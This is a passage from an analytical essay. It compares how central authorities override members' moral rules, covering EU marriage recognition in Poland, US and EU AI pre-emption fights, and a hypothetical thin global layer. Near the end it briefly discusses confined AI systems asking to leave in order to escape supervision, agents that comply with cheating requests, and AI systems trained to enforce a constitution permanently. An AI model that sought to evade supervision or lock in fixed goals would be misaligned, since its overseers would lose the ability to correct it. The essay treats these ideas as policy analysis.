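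Members can sometimes resist. Luku compares the Polish case with an earlier one about an Austrian woman who had acquired a noble title through adoption in Germany. Austria registered the title but later removed it from her name. The Court accepted the removal because Austria had abolished the nobility for the sake of equality, which is also a principle of EU law. Poland could not point to any such shared principle. A member's moral rule is thus safest when the Court already agrees with the value behind it, so members whose values differ from the Court's get the least protection.

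Recognition soon extended to couples who had hardly moved. In May 2026 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled for Polish residents who had gone to Germany or Madeira just to marry. Mateusz Wąsik argues in Verfassungsblog's *Rewriting Marriage After Trojan* (2026) that these rulings went beyond what EU law required, and that one of the judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights instead. He also thinks equality made the extension hard to resist, because a state that recognises the marriages of couples who lived abroad struggles to justify giving fewer rights to a couple who went for a weekend.

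The government changed its official forms to allow such entries. In July the Constitutional Tribunal found the change partly unconstitutional, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish court finds regulation allowing foreign same-sex marriage registration unconstitutional* (2026), but ministers regard the tribunal as improperly constituted and went ahead. By the end of August, 84 couples had registered foreign marriages under the new rules, and a minister saw signs of couples travelling abroad to marry (Notes from Poland, *Poland has begun paying benefits to same-sex couples who married abroad*, 2026). In September the finance minister gave registered couples the same tax treatment as other spouses, including joint returns and relief from inheritance tax. Notes from Poland's *Poland extends tax rights to same-sex couples with foreign marriages* (2026) reports that he expected the decision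 to affect several hundred people.

Freedom of movement was only one cause of this change. Poland's government had wanted to give same-sex couples some limited rights, but the president vetoed its bill. The Luxembourg ruling then let ministers give married same-sex couples more rights by regulation than the bill would have given them. This is the kind of help from the EU that Garben describes. Polish scholars also disagree about whether their constitution ever prevented recognition. I-CONnect's *The Curious Life of Article 18* mentions Ewa Łętowska's view that the article on marriage sets a minimum, which parliament may extend to other couples. Poland still performs no same-sex marriages, but this now mainly affects couples who cannot or will not travel.

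A thin global layer could avoid much of this by guaranteeing only a right to leave, without a right to return. The Polish case arose because EU citizens have a right to come home. A community that did not have to readmit people who left would seldom have to recognise the legal status they acquired elsewhere.

But people also carry a status with them when they leave, and the centre cannot ignore it. The Fugitive Slave Clause of the US Constitution was a central rule about movement. If a person "held to Service or Labour" in one state escaped into another, the second state could not free that person and had to hand them back.

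Margaret Morgan had lived almost as a free woman in Maryland, although her parents' owner had never formally freed her. In 1832 she moved to Pennsylvania with her husband, a free Black man. Five years later Edward Prigg and three other men, acting for the owner's heir, seized her and her children. A local magistrate refused to approve the removal, but the men took them to Maryland anyway. Pennsylvania convicted Prigg under a law against carrying Black people off into slavery. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the Constitution's fugitive slave clause gave owners a "positive, unqualified right" that no state could restrict, but he indicated that states did not have to help enforce it. Several northern states then forbade their officials to take part, and Congress responded with the harsher Fugitive Slave Act of 1850.

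*Prigg* and *Wojewoda Mazowiecki* have the same legal form, because in each the centre made one state honour a status that another had created. Pennsylvania had to recognise the ownership of a woman, and Poland a marriage.

A global layer could adopt the opposite rule, that no community has to return someone who leaves. It would still need exceptions, because most communities would want to try a murderer who had fled. But if a community made abandoning its religion a crime, anyone who left because they had abandoned it would also be a fugitive under its law. The central body would then have to decide which crimes justified a return, and it could hardly do that without judging the communities' laws.

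### Who may choose for a child?

A three-year-old cannot go to an embassy and ask to leave, so someone else decides where she lives and what she learns. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents had refused to send their children to school beyond the eighth grade, at about fourteen, although Wisconsin required attendance until sixteen. The Supreme Court sided with the parents, partly because high school would expose the children to values that conflicted with the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas objected that only one of the children had told the court what she wanted. He wrote that a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish, and that the parents' choice of schooling could permanently close off that life.

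Neither result is neutral, because two more years of school make it easier for children to leave the Amish and an exemption makes it harder. UniGov's class would take much less of a child's time, but it would not necessarily give children the skills to earn a living in the communities it covered.

Parents may also disagree about leaving, as when a mother leaves a community with her son but his father wants to stay. If the central body always lets children go with the parent who leaves, parents who stay can lose their children without a hearing. If children must always remain, many mothers will never leave. Governments have already had to write a rule for such disputes. Under a 1980 Hague convention that now binds more than a hundred countries, a child whom one parent has wrongfully taken abroad must usually go back, so that courts in the country where the child lived can decide custody. A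 court may refuse if return would put the child at grave risk. To decide that, judges examine violence at home and how well the other country protects people from it.

Luku finds no clear answer in the EU judges' rulings on whether a state that must fully recognise a same-sex marriage must also recognise both spouses as parents. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has ruled out letting his government's measures lead to adoption by same-sex couples (Ancsy, 2026, *A lengyel anyakönyvi hivatalok kötelesek bejegyezni a külföldön kötött melegházasságokat*). A couple who adopted a child abroad and then moved to Poland would test that position.

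### Moral rules that survived exit

Ireland is the best evidence that a central body can protect exit without overriding a community's moral rules. In February 1992 an Irish judge ordered a fourteen-year-old girl, pregnant after a rape, not to leave the country for an abortion. He accepted that European law gave her a right to travel for a service, but held that Ireland's moral policy justified an exception. The Supreme Court lifted the order in March because the girl was at risk of suicide, although most of its judges thought courts could still stop other women from going. That November, voters amended the constitution to protect the freedom to travel for an abortion and to obtain information about clinics abroad. They kept the ban on abortion in Ireland until 2018, when about two-thirds voted to remove it.

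For 26 years, then, Ireland combined a protected right to leave with one of Europe's strictest abortion laws, and European institutions did not force it to choose between them. The EU's governments had added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that shielded the Irish ban from EU law, and they later declared that the protocol was not meant to restrict travel. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights let Ireland refuse abortions sought for reasons of health or well-being, partly because women could lawfully have them abroad. The right to leave thus helped protect a community's moral rule from outside judges. The court ruled against Ireland only in the case of a woman with cancer, who had no way to find out whether she qualified for a lawful abortion at home.

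American states offer similar evidence. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, about a dozen states have banned nearly all abortions, and well over 100,000 people a year have crossed state lines to have one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2022 that the right to interstate travel prevented a state from stopping them. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Alabama could not prosecute groups that helped its residents obtain lawful abortions elsewhere, but the state kept its ban. Idaho still prohibits marijuana, although its residents can drive to Oregon and smoke it legally.

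When a Polish woman travels abroad for an abortion, it is over before she returns, and Poland does not have to recognise anything. But a marriage made abroad has consequences at home for decades, in hospitals, tax offices and probate courts. If people are free to go elsewhere for both, communities can probably keep their own rules more easily about acts than about lasting relationships.

Even so, Idaho made it a crime in 2023 to help a minor obtain an abortion while hiding it from her parents, including by driving her part of the way to another state. In 2024 an appeals court let the state enforce most of that law while a lawsuit continued. Idaho had not barred anyone from leaving, but judges still had to decide who could help a girl leave and whether her parents had to know.

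### Formal and effective exit

From late 1992 Irish women had formal exit, meaning that no official could lawfully stop them from going abroad for an abortion. Effective exit, the real ability to leave, also required money for the journey and the clinic, time away from work, and papers that would let a woman into Britain. More than 170,000 women who had abortions in England and Wales between 1980 and 2016 gave Irish addresses. In 2014 a young asylum seeker who was pregnant after a rape could not make the journey, despite her formal freedom to go, because she had neither the right papers nor enough money.

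A central body that guarantees formal exit has to find out what the community did, such as whether anyone confiscated a passport. If it guarantees effective exit, it has to find out what a particular person could have done, which depends on savings, schooling, health and family. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* itself observes that Americans can move to another state whenever they like but seldom do for political reasons, because property, friends, relatives and jobs keep them where they are. If ties like these count as obstacles, hardly anyone has effective exit, and the central body could justify acting on almost anything that keeps people in one place.

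Kukathas avoids this by holding that people who would lose a lot by leaving find it harder to leave but are no less free to do so. His view keeps the centre's task small, but the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that it fails the people who most need to leave. Girls in strict religious groups often receive less education than their brothers and marry young, so they are less able to leave than the men who make the rules. Okin's description is hard to dispute, but a central body that acted on it would have to regulate schooling and the age of marriage in every community, and would then no longer be thin.

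The founders could narrow the gap between the formal right to leave and the practical ability to do so by paying for exit themselves. UniGov's free tickets and open capital make leaving easier without changing any community's laws, whereas in *Shapiro* the judges made the states pay. The founders could also list the acts that count as obstruction, such as confining people, taking their documents, punishing their relatives or charging them to leave. Judges would still argue about what the list covers, as they did over the word "pay" in the EU treaties. But they could usually tell whether someone had taken a passport without forming a view on marriage or abortion.

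Neither measure would do much for a child who has never heard of anywhere else. A formal guarantee of exit that began at eighteen would come after most of her upbringing, and an effective one would require the centre to help decide how she is raised. The founders would have to either let each community decide what its children learn about the outside world or decide it for all of them.

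## Who decides AI rules in the United States and the European Union?

American states and EU countries have begun to write their own laws on AI, and in both unions the centre has tried to limit what they may do. The EU did this by statute, passing the AI Act in 2024, while the US federal government spent 2025 and 2026 trying to override state laws without passing a statute. Many of these rules are technical, but some settle moral questions, such as whether hiring software may put one racial group at a disadvantage by accident, or whether the police may scan every face in a crowd.

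### Overriding the states without a statute

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules let such a bill pass by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband grants. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the condition. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, was worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate, subjects on which states had passed laws and Congress mostly had not. Her reasons fit Bednar's view that politicians who defend the states usually do so because of the policy at hand.

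House Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). That attempt also failed, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Lori Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who later co-wrote the leading federal bill on the subject.

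President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He objected that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. He also objected that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models and that some state laws apply outside the state's borders.

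A president cannot repeal a state law. He can only direct federal officials to use powers they already have, and the order relied on several of these:

- The Attorney General had to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that passed them ineligible for part of a $42 billion broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants, including a promise not to enforce an AI law while the money lasted.
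- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had to look for ways to override state laws under existing federal statutes.

The grant condition resembled the one that raised the drinking age, but Congress had written that one. This time the president wanted to add a condition to broadband money that Congress had already set aside. The order limited officials to what federal law allowed, and nobody had tested that limit. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from mid-June, found no sign that the White House had withheld any money. State legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

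In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for the statute it lacked to override state AI laws. eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* describes a four-page framework under which Congress would override those that impose "undue burdens". The framework had no legal force. It would have left states free to enforce general child-protection laws, and the December order had likewise exempted child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI. So even the administration's plan left states some moral questions, but only those the administration selected.

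### Does a state AI law burden interstate commerce?

Colorado's 2024 AI law became the test case. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring or lending did not discriminate, including through unequal results that nobody intended. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four claims: that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

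The commerce claim depends on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Judges have long held that because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate trade, states may not obstruct that trade even where Congress has passed no law. Supporters of the claim argue that when a developer trains one model and offers it across the country, a change required by Colorado also reaches people in Ohio, who never voted for Colorado's legislators. They also argue that if several states demand different changes, the developer may be unable to satisfy them all, and the strictest state in effect sets the rules for everyone.

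The best reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected farmers' challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Voters had passed the ban largely because they thought the practice cruel. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it had large effects in other states. The doctrine mainly forbids states to favour their own businesses over outsiders, and California had treated all farmers alike. Most of the justices also accepted that a law can fail if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. But they split five to four on whether the farmers had a case, and they disagreed about whether judges can weigh money against a moral benefit.

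Colorado's law was easier to defend than California's pork rule in one respect, because it concerned decisions about people in Colorado. A company could use different hiring software there, or none. State laws on how developers manage the most dangerous risks of their models are harder to defend, since a company can hardly run one safety programme for California and another for Nevada. But these laws tend to have similar requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that match what companies already do became law. That weakens the claim that states have created an unworkable patchwork, at least for now.

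According to Biometric Update, the White House framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This is a good argument that Congress may regulate it, which hardly anyone disputes after eight decades of a broad commerce power, but it does not follow that the states must stop regulating it while Congress does nothing.

The federal government joined xAI's suit on 24 April, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, as PPC Land (2026) notes. Trump's order had listed interstate commerce among the grounds for such challenges, but the Justice Department announced a claim based on equal protection. It argued that Colorado was forcing companies to prevent unintended differences between races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Americans disagree about whether an unequal result is unjust if nobody intended it, and the administration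 was asking a federal court to stop every state from adopting Colorado's position.

On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the law, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that relies mainly on notice to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, regretted the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but they cannot fully explain the retreat. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with misgivings, and legislators had already postponed it because they could not agree on how to change it.

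On 1 July, the FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. They relied on implied pre-emption, under which a state law gives way to a federal law that conflicts with it, even if Congress never mentioned state law. A federal statute forbids companies to deceive consumers. The argument is that if a state makes a company alter a model's truthful answers to avoid unequal results, it is requiring the company to deceive people, so the company cannot obey both laws.

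The argument assumes, without showing, that correcting an AI system for bias makes it less accurate and deceives customers. Correcting a hiring program that ranks applicants may make its predictions more accurate or less, and a customer who knows about the correction has not obviously been deceived. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. In any case, a policy statement would only announce how the commissioners read their statute, and judges would still have to agree with them. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed its original law, which was the statement's main example.

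### From a ceiling to a floor

Congress could settle most of this by passing a law. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill that would have pre-empted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, they narrowed the pre-emption and introduced the bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

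The bill covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and pay for an independent audit every year. The very largest would also have to give a licensed outside body ongoing access to their records. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for up to 90 days at a time.

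In return, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The sponsors were targeting California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control of what their own agencies buy.

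This is a ceiling, because states could not set stricter rules. On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed a floor, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. If the federal law required one audit a year, for example, Illinois could require two, but no state could exempt a developer from the federal one.

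A floor lets states pass stricter rules but not weaker ones. Someone must therefore decide which laws are "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast raises but doesn't answer. Suppose a state required developers to publish every dangerous ability they found in a model. This would inform criminals as well as the public, and a federal official or judge would have to decide whether it made people safer. The exemption for rules on users has a similar weakness, because many companies both develop a model and run the chatbot built on it. If courts read "developer" broadly, a state law about how chatbots treat lonely adults might count as regulating developers.

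Trahan's new version would displace fewer state laws but give the federal government more power over companies. Officials could order a developer to fix particular problems or pause a model, and developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. A central body can therefore grow without taking much power from its members, if it regulates something they had not.

By mid-September, no AI bill had reached a vote in the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto what it passes. Trahan pointed out on 1 December that California's frontier law had been in effect since January and that many of the world's leading AI companies were still based there. California was also preparing to certify outside evaluators, and New York's governor wanted to extend the RAISE Act. A year after the executive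 order, the federal government had not overturned any state AI law in court or by statute.

### A product law with moral bans

The EU settled the question much earlier. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when no member state had a comprehensive AI law, and the Act took effect in August 2024. It rests mainly on Article 114, the EU's internal market power. It also relies on the EU's power over data protection for limits on a few police uses of AI, such as facial recognition.

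According to the preamble, the EU needed common rules because some countries had begun to consider their own, and differing rules would make it harder to sell AI systems across borders. As with tobacco advertising, legislators were acting largely to prevent obstacles they predicted. The common rules mean, according to the preamble, that members may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it.

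Most of the Act works like the EU's laws on lifts or toys. Systems that could do serious harm, such as those used to sort job applications, mark exams or assess who may receive benefits, have to meet standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A system that meets them can be sold anywhere in the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Commission alone supervises these developers.

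Article 5 is different because it bans some uses of AI outright. According to the preamble, these practices contradict EU values, including human dignity, freedom and equality. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions, to read employees' or pupils' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons), or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from their face. They also may not use social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did.

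A town might use AI to give residents points for volunteering and looking after elderly parents, and put those with few points at the bottom of the list for public housing. Many people would hate to live there, but others might think the scheme fairer than one that ignores how people treat their neighbours. The EU's AI Act would probably forbid it, however large the local majority in favour. A common ban on social scoring does little for trade in scoring systems, but the Court of Justice had already accepted, in the oral tobacco case, that a market law may ban a product.

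Ambassadors from all 27 member governments endorsed the final text in February 2024, so in that sense the members consented. But the treaties do not list a power to decide how a society may judge its citizens, and a future government that changed its mind could not leave the ban on its own. This is a mild case of competence creep, of the kind Garben finds least troubling.

### What the Act leaves to members

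The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. In the United States, by contrast, defence is the federal government's clearest task. The exemption also leaves a large gap in the Act's bans, because a government that wants to watch its own citizens may describe the surveillance as national security.

Members may also pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does, or encourage unions and employers to agree on such protection. So a member could forbid employers to dismiss anyone on the advice of software. A member may ban police from using live facial recognition in public places, or permit it only for a short list of purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Ireland and Denmark are exempt from some of the police rules because of their treaty opt-outs.

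Hungary has tested the limit that the EU's AI Act places on facial recognition. When its parliament restricted Pride marches in March 2025, it also let the police use the technology to identify people who attended banned assemblies. The Act does not permit live identification for this purpose, but it has looser rules for identifying people later from recordings, so the legality of a search depends largely on how soon the police run it. The Act could make a moral rule like Hungary's harder to enforce without changing the rule.

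Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025. Children under 14 now need their parents' consent to use AI systems, and anyone who spreads a harmful deepfake can go to prison for up to five years. Other EU countries can probably pass similar rules through criminal or family law, but they cannot add their own technical requirements for a system that the EU AI Act already covers.

A member that wants stricter rules on moral grounds also faces a problem of timing. Under Article 114, a country that already has a stricter law when the EU harmonises a subject may ask the Commission to let it keep that law, and public morality is one of the accepted reasons. A country that wants to introduce a stricter law afterwards cannot do so on moral grounds alone. It needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and a problem specific to that country. Hardly any member had an AI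 law before 2024, so hardly any could use the more generous rule.

EU legislators have since revised the Act, mostly to ease its burden on companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards were late and businesses had complained. It also proposed giving its own AI Office more of the supervision that the Act had left to national authorities. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on new dates, December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so a package meant to simplify the law added another moral prohibition. The delay gave member states no new freedom to legislate.

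### What each centre has taken

| Choice | American state, December 2026 | EU member |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to score people on their general conduct | State decides | EU bans it |
| Whether schools and employers may use AI to read emotions | State decides | EU bans it, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Whether police may use live facial recognition in public | State decides for its own police | Member may ban it, or allow it within EU limits |
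| How to treat unintended bias in hiring software | State decides, but risks a federal lawsuit | EU sets the standards for the software; member may protect workers further |
| What frontier developers must do about catastrophic risks | State decides, unless Congress passes a law | EU decides |
| How to use AI for national security | Mostly federal | Member decides |

The European Union has taken more choices about AI from its member countries than the US federal government has taken from the states. The difference comes from political agreement rather than from the EU having more power. Congress could ban social scoring under its commerce power, and could probably order every state to accept it, but no majority in Congress has agreed on what to do. European governments mostly wanted a common law, and the EU's power over its internal market was broad enough to pass one. The breadth of a central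 authority's powers is therefore a poor guide to how much of them it will use in a particular decade.

American states have so far kept the power to set their own AI rules, but their hold on it is weaker than it looks in the table. Colorado gave up most of its fairness rule while facing two lawsuits that no court had decided. The threat of losing broadband money could put similar pressure on a poorer state. This kind of pressure leaves no statute that voters can read or a later Congress can repeal. EU members have lost more of their power to set AI rules, but what they lost is written in EU law.

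The American delay has also let states experiment. California required safety plans, Illinois added independent audits, and the FRONTIER Act includes both ideas. The EU, by contrast, banned social scoring before any member state had tried a version its own citizens might have wanted, so Europeans will have little local experience to draw on if they ever reconsider.

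## Would advanced AI help or hinder keeping a global layer thin?

No global body has binding power over AI. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

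The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can tell anyone what to do. Both were created by a 2025 General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel has 40 experts, who are to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The conference lasts up to two days. Neither may deal with military AI, and both rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue them.

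Their subjects are much broader than their powers. The Dialogue covers the ethical and cultural implications of AI as well as safety. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven fields, one of which includes "cultural and individual flourishing", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). At the Dialogue's first session in Geneva that month, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*. If governments gave these bodies power to issue orders without first cutting the list of subjects, the global layer would not be thin. For now, the bodies are more likely to fail by becoming irrelevant. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) warns that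 scientific bodies "lose authority and wither" when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy.

Britain wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
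- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm".

The announcement describes no new body to enforce the guardrails. Britain is seeking this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The last guardrail is harmless in a declaration, but including it in the charter of a body with a court would encourage that body to decide what is good.

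Campaigners have proposed stronger institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several of these proposals, including PauseAI's plan for an international AI safety agency. Governments are not close to creating one. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

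### How a narrow task could widen

Suppose governments nevertheless created a global layer whose only tasks were to protect exit and to stop anyone from building AI that could kill large numbers of people elsewhere. Even communities that agree on little else might accept that. But many local choices about AI affect outsiders. Filburn's wheat mattered only when judges added it to the wheat of many other farmers, whereas a single community that released a model able to design a deadly virus could endanger everyone. Adding up the effects of many communities' choices would then bring milder effects within the global layer's reach. Flattering chatbots in one town do little to its neighbours, but in ten thousand towns they might change what people everywhere believe.

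Technical progress could also widen the task without any change in the charter. Suppose the layer may inspect only training runs that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for a given dangerous ability to a third each year, which is an invented rate but not an extravagant one. To keep controlling the same danger, the layer would have to lower its threshold to:

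10²⁶ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations after five years

10²⁶ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations after ten years

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could complete the second run in about seven weeks. Inspectors who started with a few enormous data centres would end up concerned with anyone who owned a good chip. If the charter fixed the threshold instead, the layer would stay thin but gradually stop doing its job.

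Inspectors would also need to see what people were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the main cheats would be well-resourced governments, which is sensible but pushes inspectors towards more intrusive methods. Counting chips or measuring a building's electricity use tells them little about a community's private life, but reading what people ask their AI systems would tell them a great deal. With a small change to its instructions, a program that searches those conversations for plans to make a virus could search for blasphemy or complaints about the global layer.

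Cost has limited central power more than lawyers tend to notice. American officials regulated wheat by the acre partly because they could not watch every sale. If a global layer interviewed everyone privately for half an hour a year about whether they were free to leave, it would need over two million full-time interviewers. AI could conduct the same interviews at a tiny fraction of the cost.

An AI interviewer would benefit people who cannot ask for help. In Kukathas's Federation of Liberty, outsiders may not enter a community to find out who wants rescuing, and a child who has never heard of anywhere else will not apply to an embassy. An AI interviewer could find that child, but it would also record what every family believes and how it raises its children. Somebody at the centre would then have to decide what to do with those records.

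Human officials can also refuse to take part. After *Prigg*, several northern states kept their officials out of slave-catching. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, point out that AI agents loyal only to their government would lack the moral scruples of human staff, would be less likely to leak, and would have no careers or foreign bank accounts to protect. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. They are concerned with governments that break treaties, but a global layer staffed by such agents would raise the same worries.

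A global layer would have no outside, either. Someone who dislikes the EU can move to Norway, and the United Kingdom could leave it altogether. Nobody can move out of a worldwide authority, and a community that renounced it would still be on the same planet, within reach of its inspectors. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the more a member would lose by withdrawing, the less the centre has to spend on the members. If withdrawal costs as much as ten yearly payments, the share of each payment that it must spend on them falls to:

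(1 − 10 × 0.1) / 2 = 0

The centre could then keep everything. A world authority would need no army against foreign states, which removes one reason for central power. But people would also have no foreign example from which to see that their own authority had gone wrong.

### Who has the right to leave?

To protect people's freedom to leave, the layer needs a way to determine who counts as a person. This is easy today, but it could become hard if engineers learned to copy a human mind into a computer, which nobody can yet do, or if many people came to believe that some AI systems had interests of their own. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss legal personhood for AI only to work out which government is responsible for an AI agent's conduct. They do not apply it to exit, so the following case is an extrapolation.

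Imagine that a woman in one community has had her mind copied. The law there treats the copy as her property. The copy contacts the global layer and asks to move to a second community, which regards copies as people and has offered it a home. A third community, whose religion holds that copying a mind is a desecration, wants the layer to have nothing to do with it. The layer has at least four ways to respond:

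| Whose definition of a person applies | Can the copy leave? | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's, which includes copies | Yes | Communities that reject the idea must let copies go as if they were human beings |
| The layer's, which excludes copies | Only if its owner agrees | The layer has decided that a mind much like a human one can be property |
| That of the community it wants to leave | No | Any community could escape the guarantee by declaring some residents not to be persons |
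| That of the community it wants to join | Yes | One community's beliefs could override property law everywhere else |

None of these is neutral. The rule that looks most modest, leaving the question to the community of origin, failed Margaret Morgan, whom Maryland law treated as property. The layer could make an exception by recognizing all biological human beings as persons. That would protect everyone now alive but also settle the question against the copy.

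Admitting the copy would raise more questions. Software usually moves by being copied, so one version could arrive while another stayed behind, and the layer would have to decide whether the first community could delete the version that stayed. To leave in practice, the software would need a computer to run on, as an Irish woman needed a ticket to England. If communities' votes in the layer depended on population, the layer would also have to decide whether a million copies counted as a million residents.

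AI systems that were never human pose a sharper problem, because developers confine them for safety. A system might ask to leave because it had interests, because someone had trained it to ask, or because it wanted to escape supervision, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which. The Manchester Compact starts from the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. A right of exit for AI systems would contradict that principle, so a body responsible for both safety and exit would have to choose between them. The choice might be easy while the dangers are so great, but it would still be a moral judgment made once for the whole world.

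### Who could stop it growing?

A global layer would lack the shared identity that helped federal governments grow, so most people would probably object if it tried to run their schools.

Powerful countries can also refuse to cooperate. The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body on its own, and any permanent member can block the Security Council. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two leading AI powers are moving further apart. As long as each can refuse, neither is likely to accept a world body that controls how it uses AI at home.

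This protects Americans and Chinese people much better than Ugandans or Hungarians. A layer that needed the great powers' consent could remain thin for them and become quite intrusive for everyone else. AI could also weaken the protection. If one country gained a decisive military lead through AI, it could set up the global layer and write the charter without the others' agreement.

### Giving the charter to an AI

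AI might be most useful against growth that happens when the text stays the same but its meaning changes. This can happen as judges retire, officials bring in new ideas, and staff learn what their largest funder wants. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work humans can, could hold an institution to the same aims for an extremely long time. Digital information can survive without errors if there are enough copies to check against one another, and an AI system with a fixed goal need not age or be replaced by a successor with different views. They think such an institution could pursue its original aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it.

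Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how founders might make a constitution permanent. They would write it, train an AI system to understand it and aim to enforce it, give that system the power to do so, and store copies in several places. This could work even if the founders' goals were bad. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this kind of permanence would be technically feasible, but that doesn't make it wise.

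Maas and Olasunkanmi propose something less drastic, a treaty-following AI agent that would carry out its government's instructions except where they breached a particular treaty. The agent would check each action against the treaty before taking it. The idea extends law-following AI, the subject of O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), from national laws to international agreements. Because such agents can read very long documents, negotiators could also write far more detailed treaties, with separate provisions for particular places and for technologies that do not exist yet.

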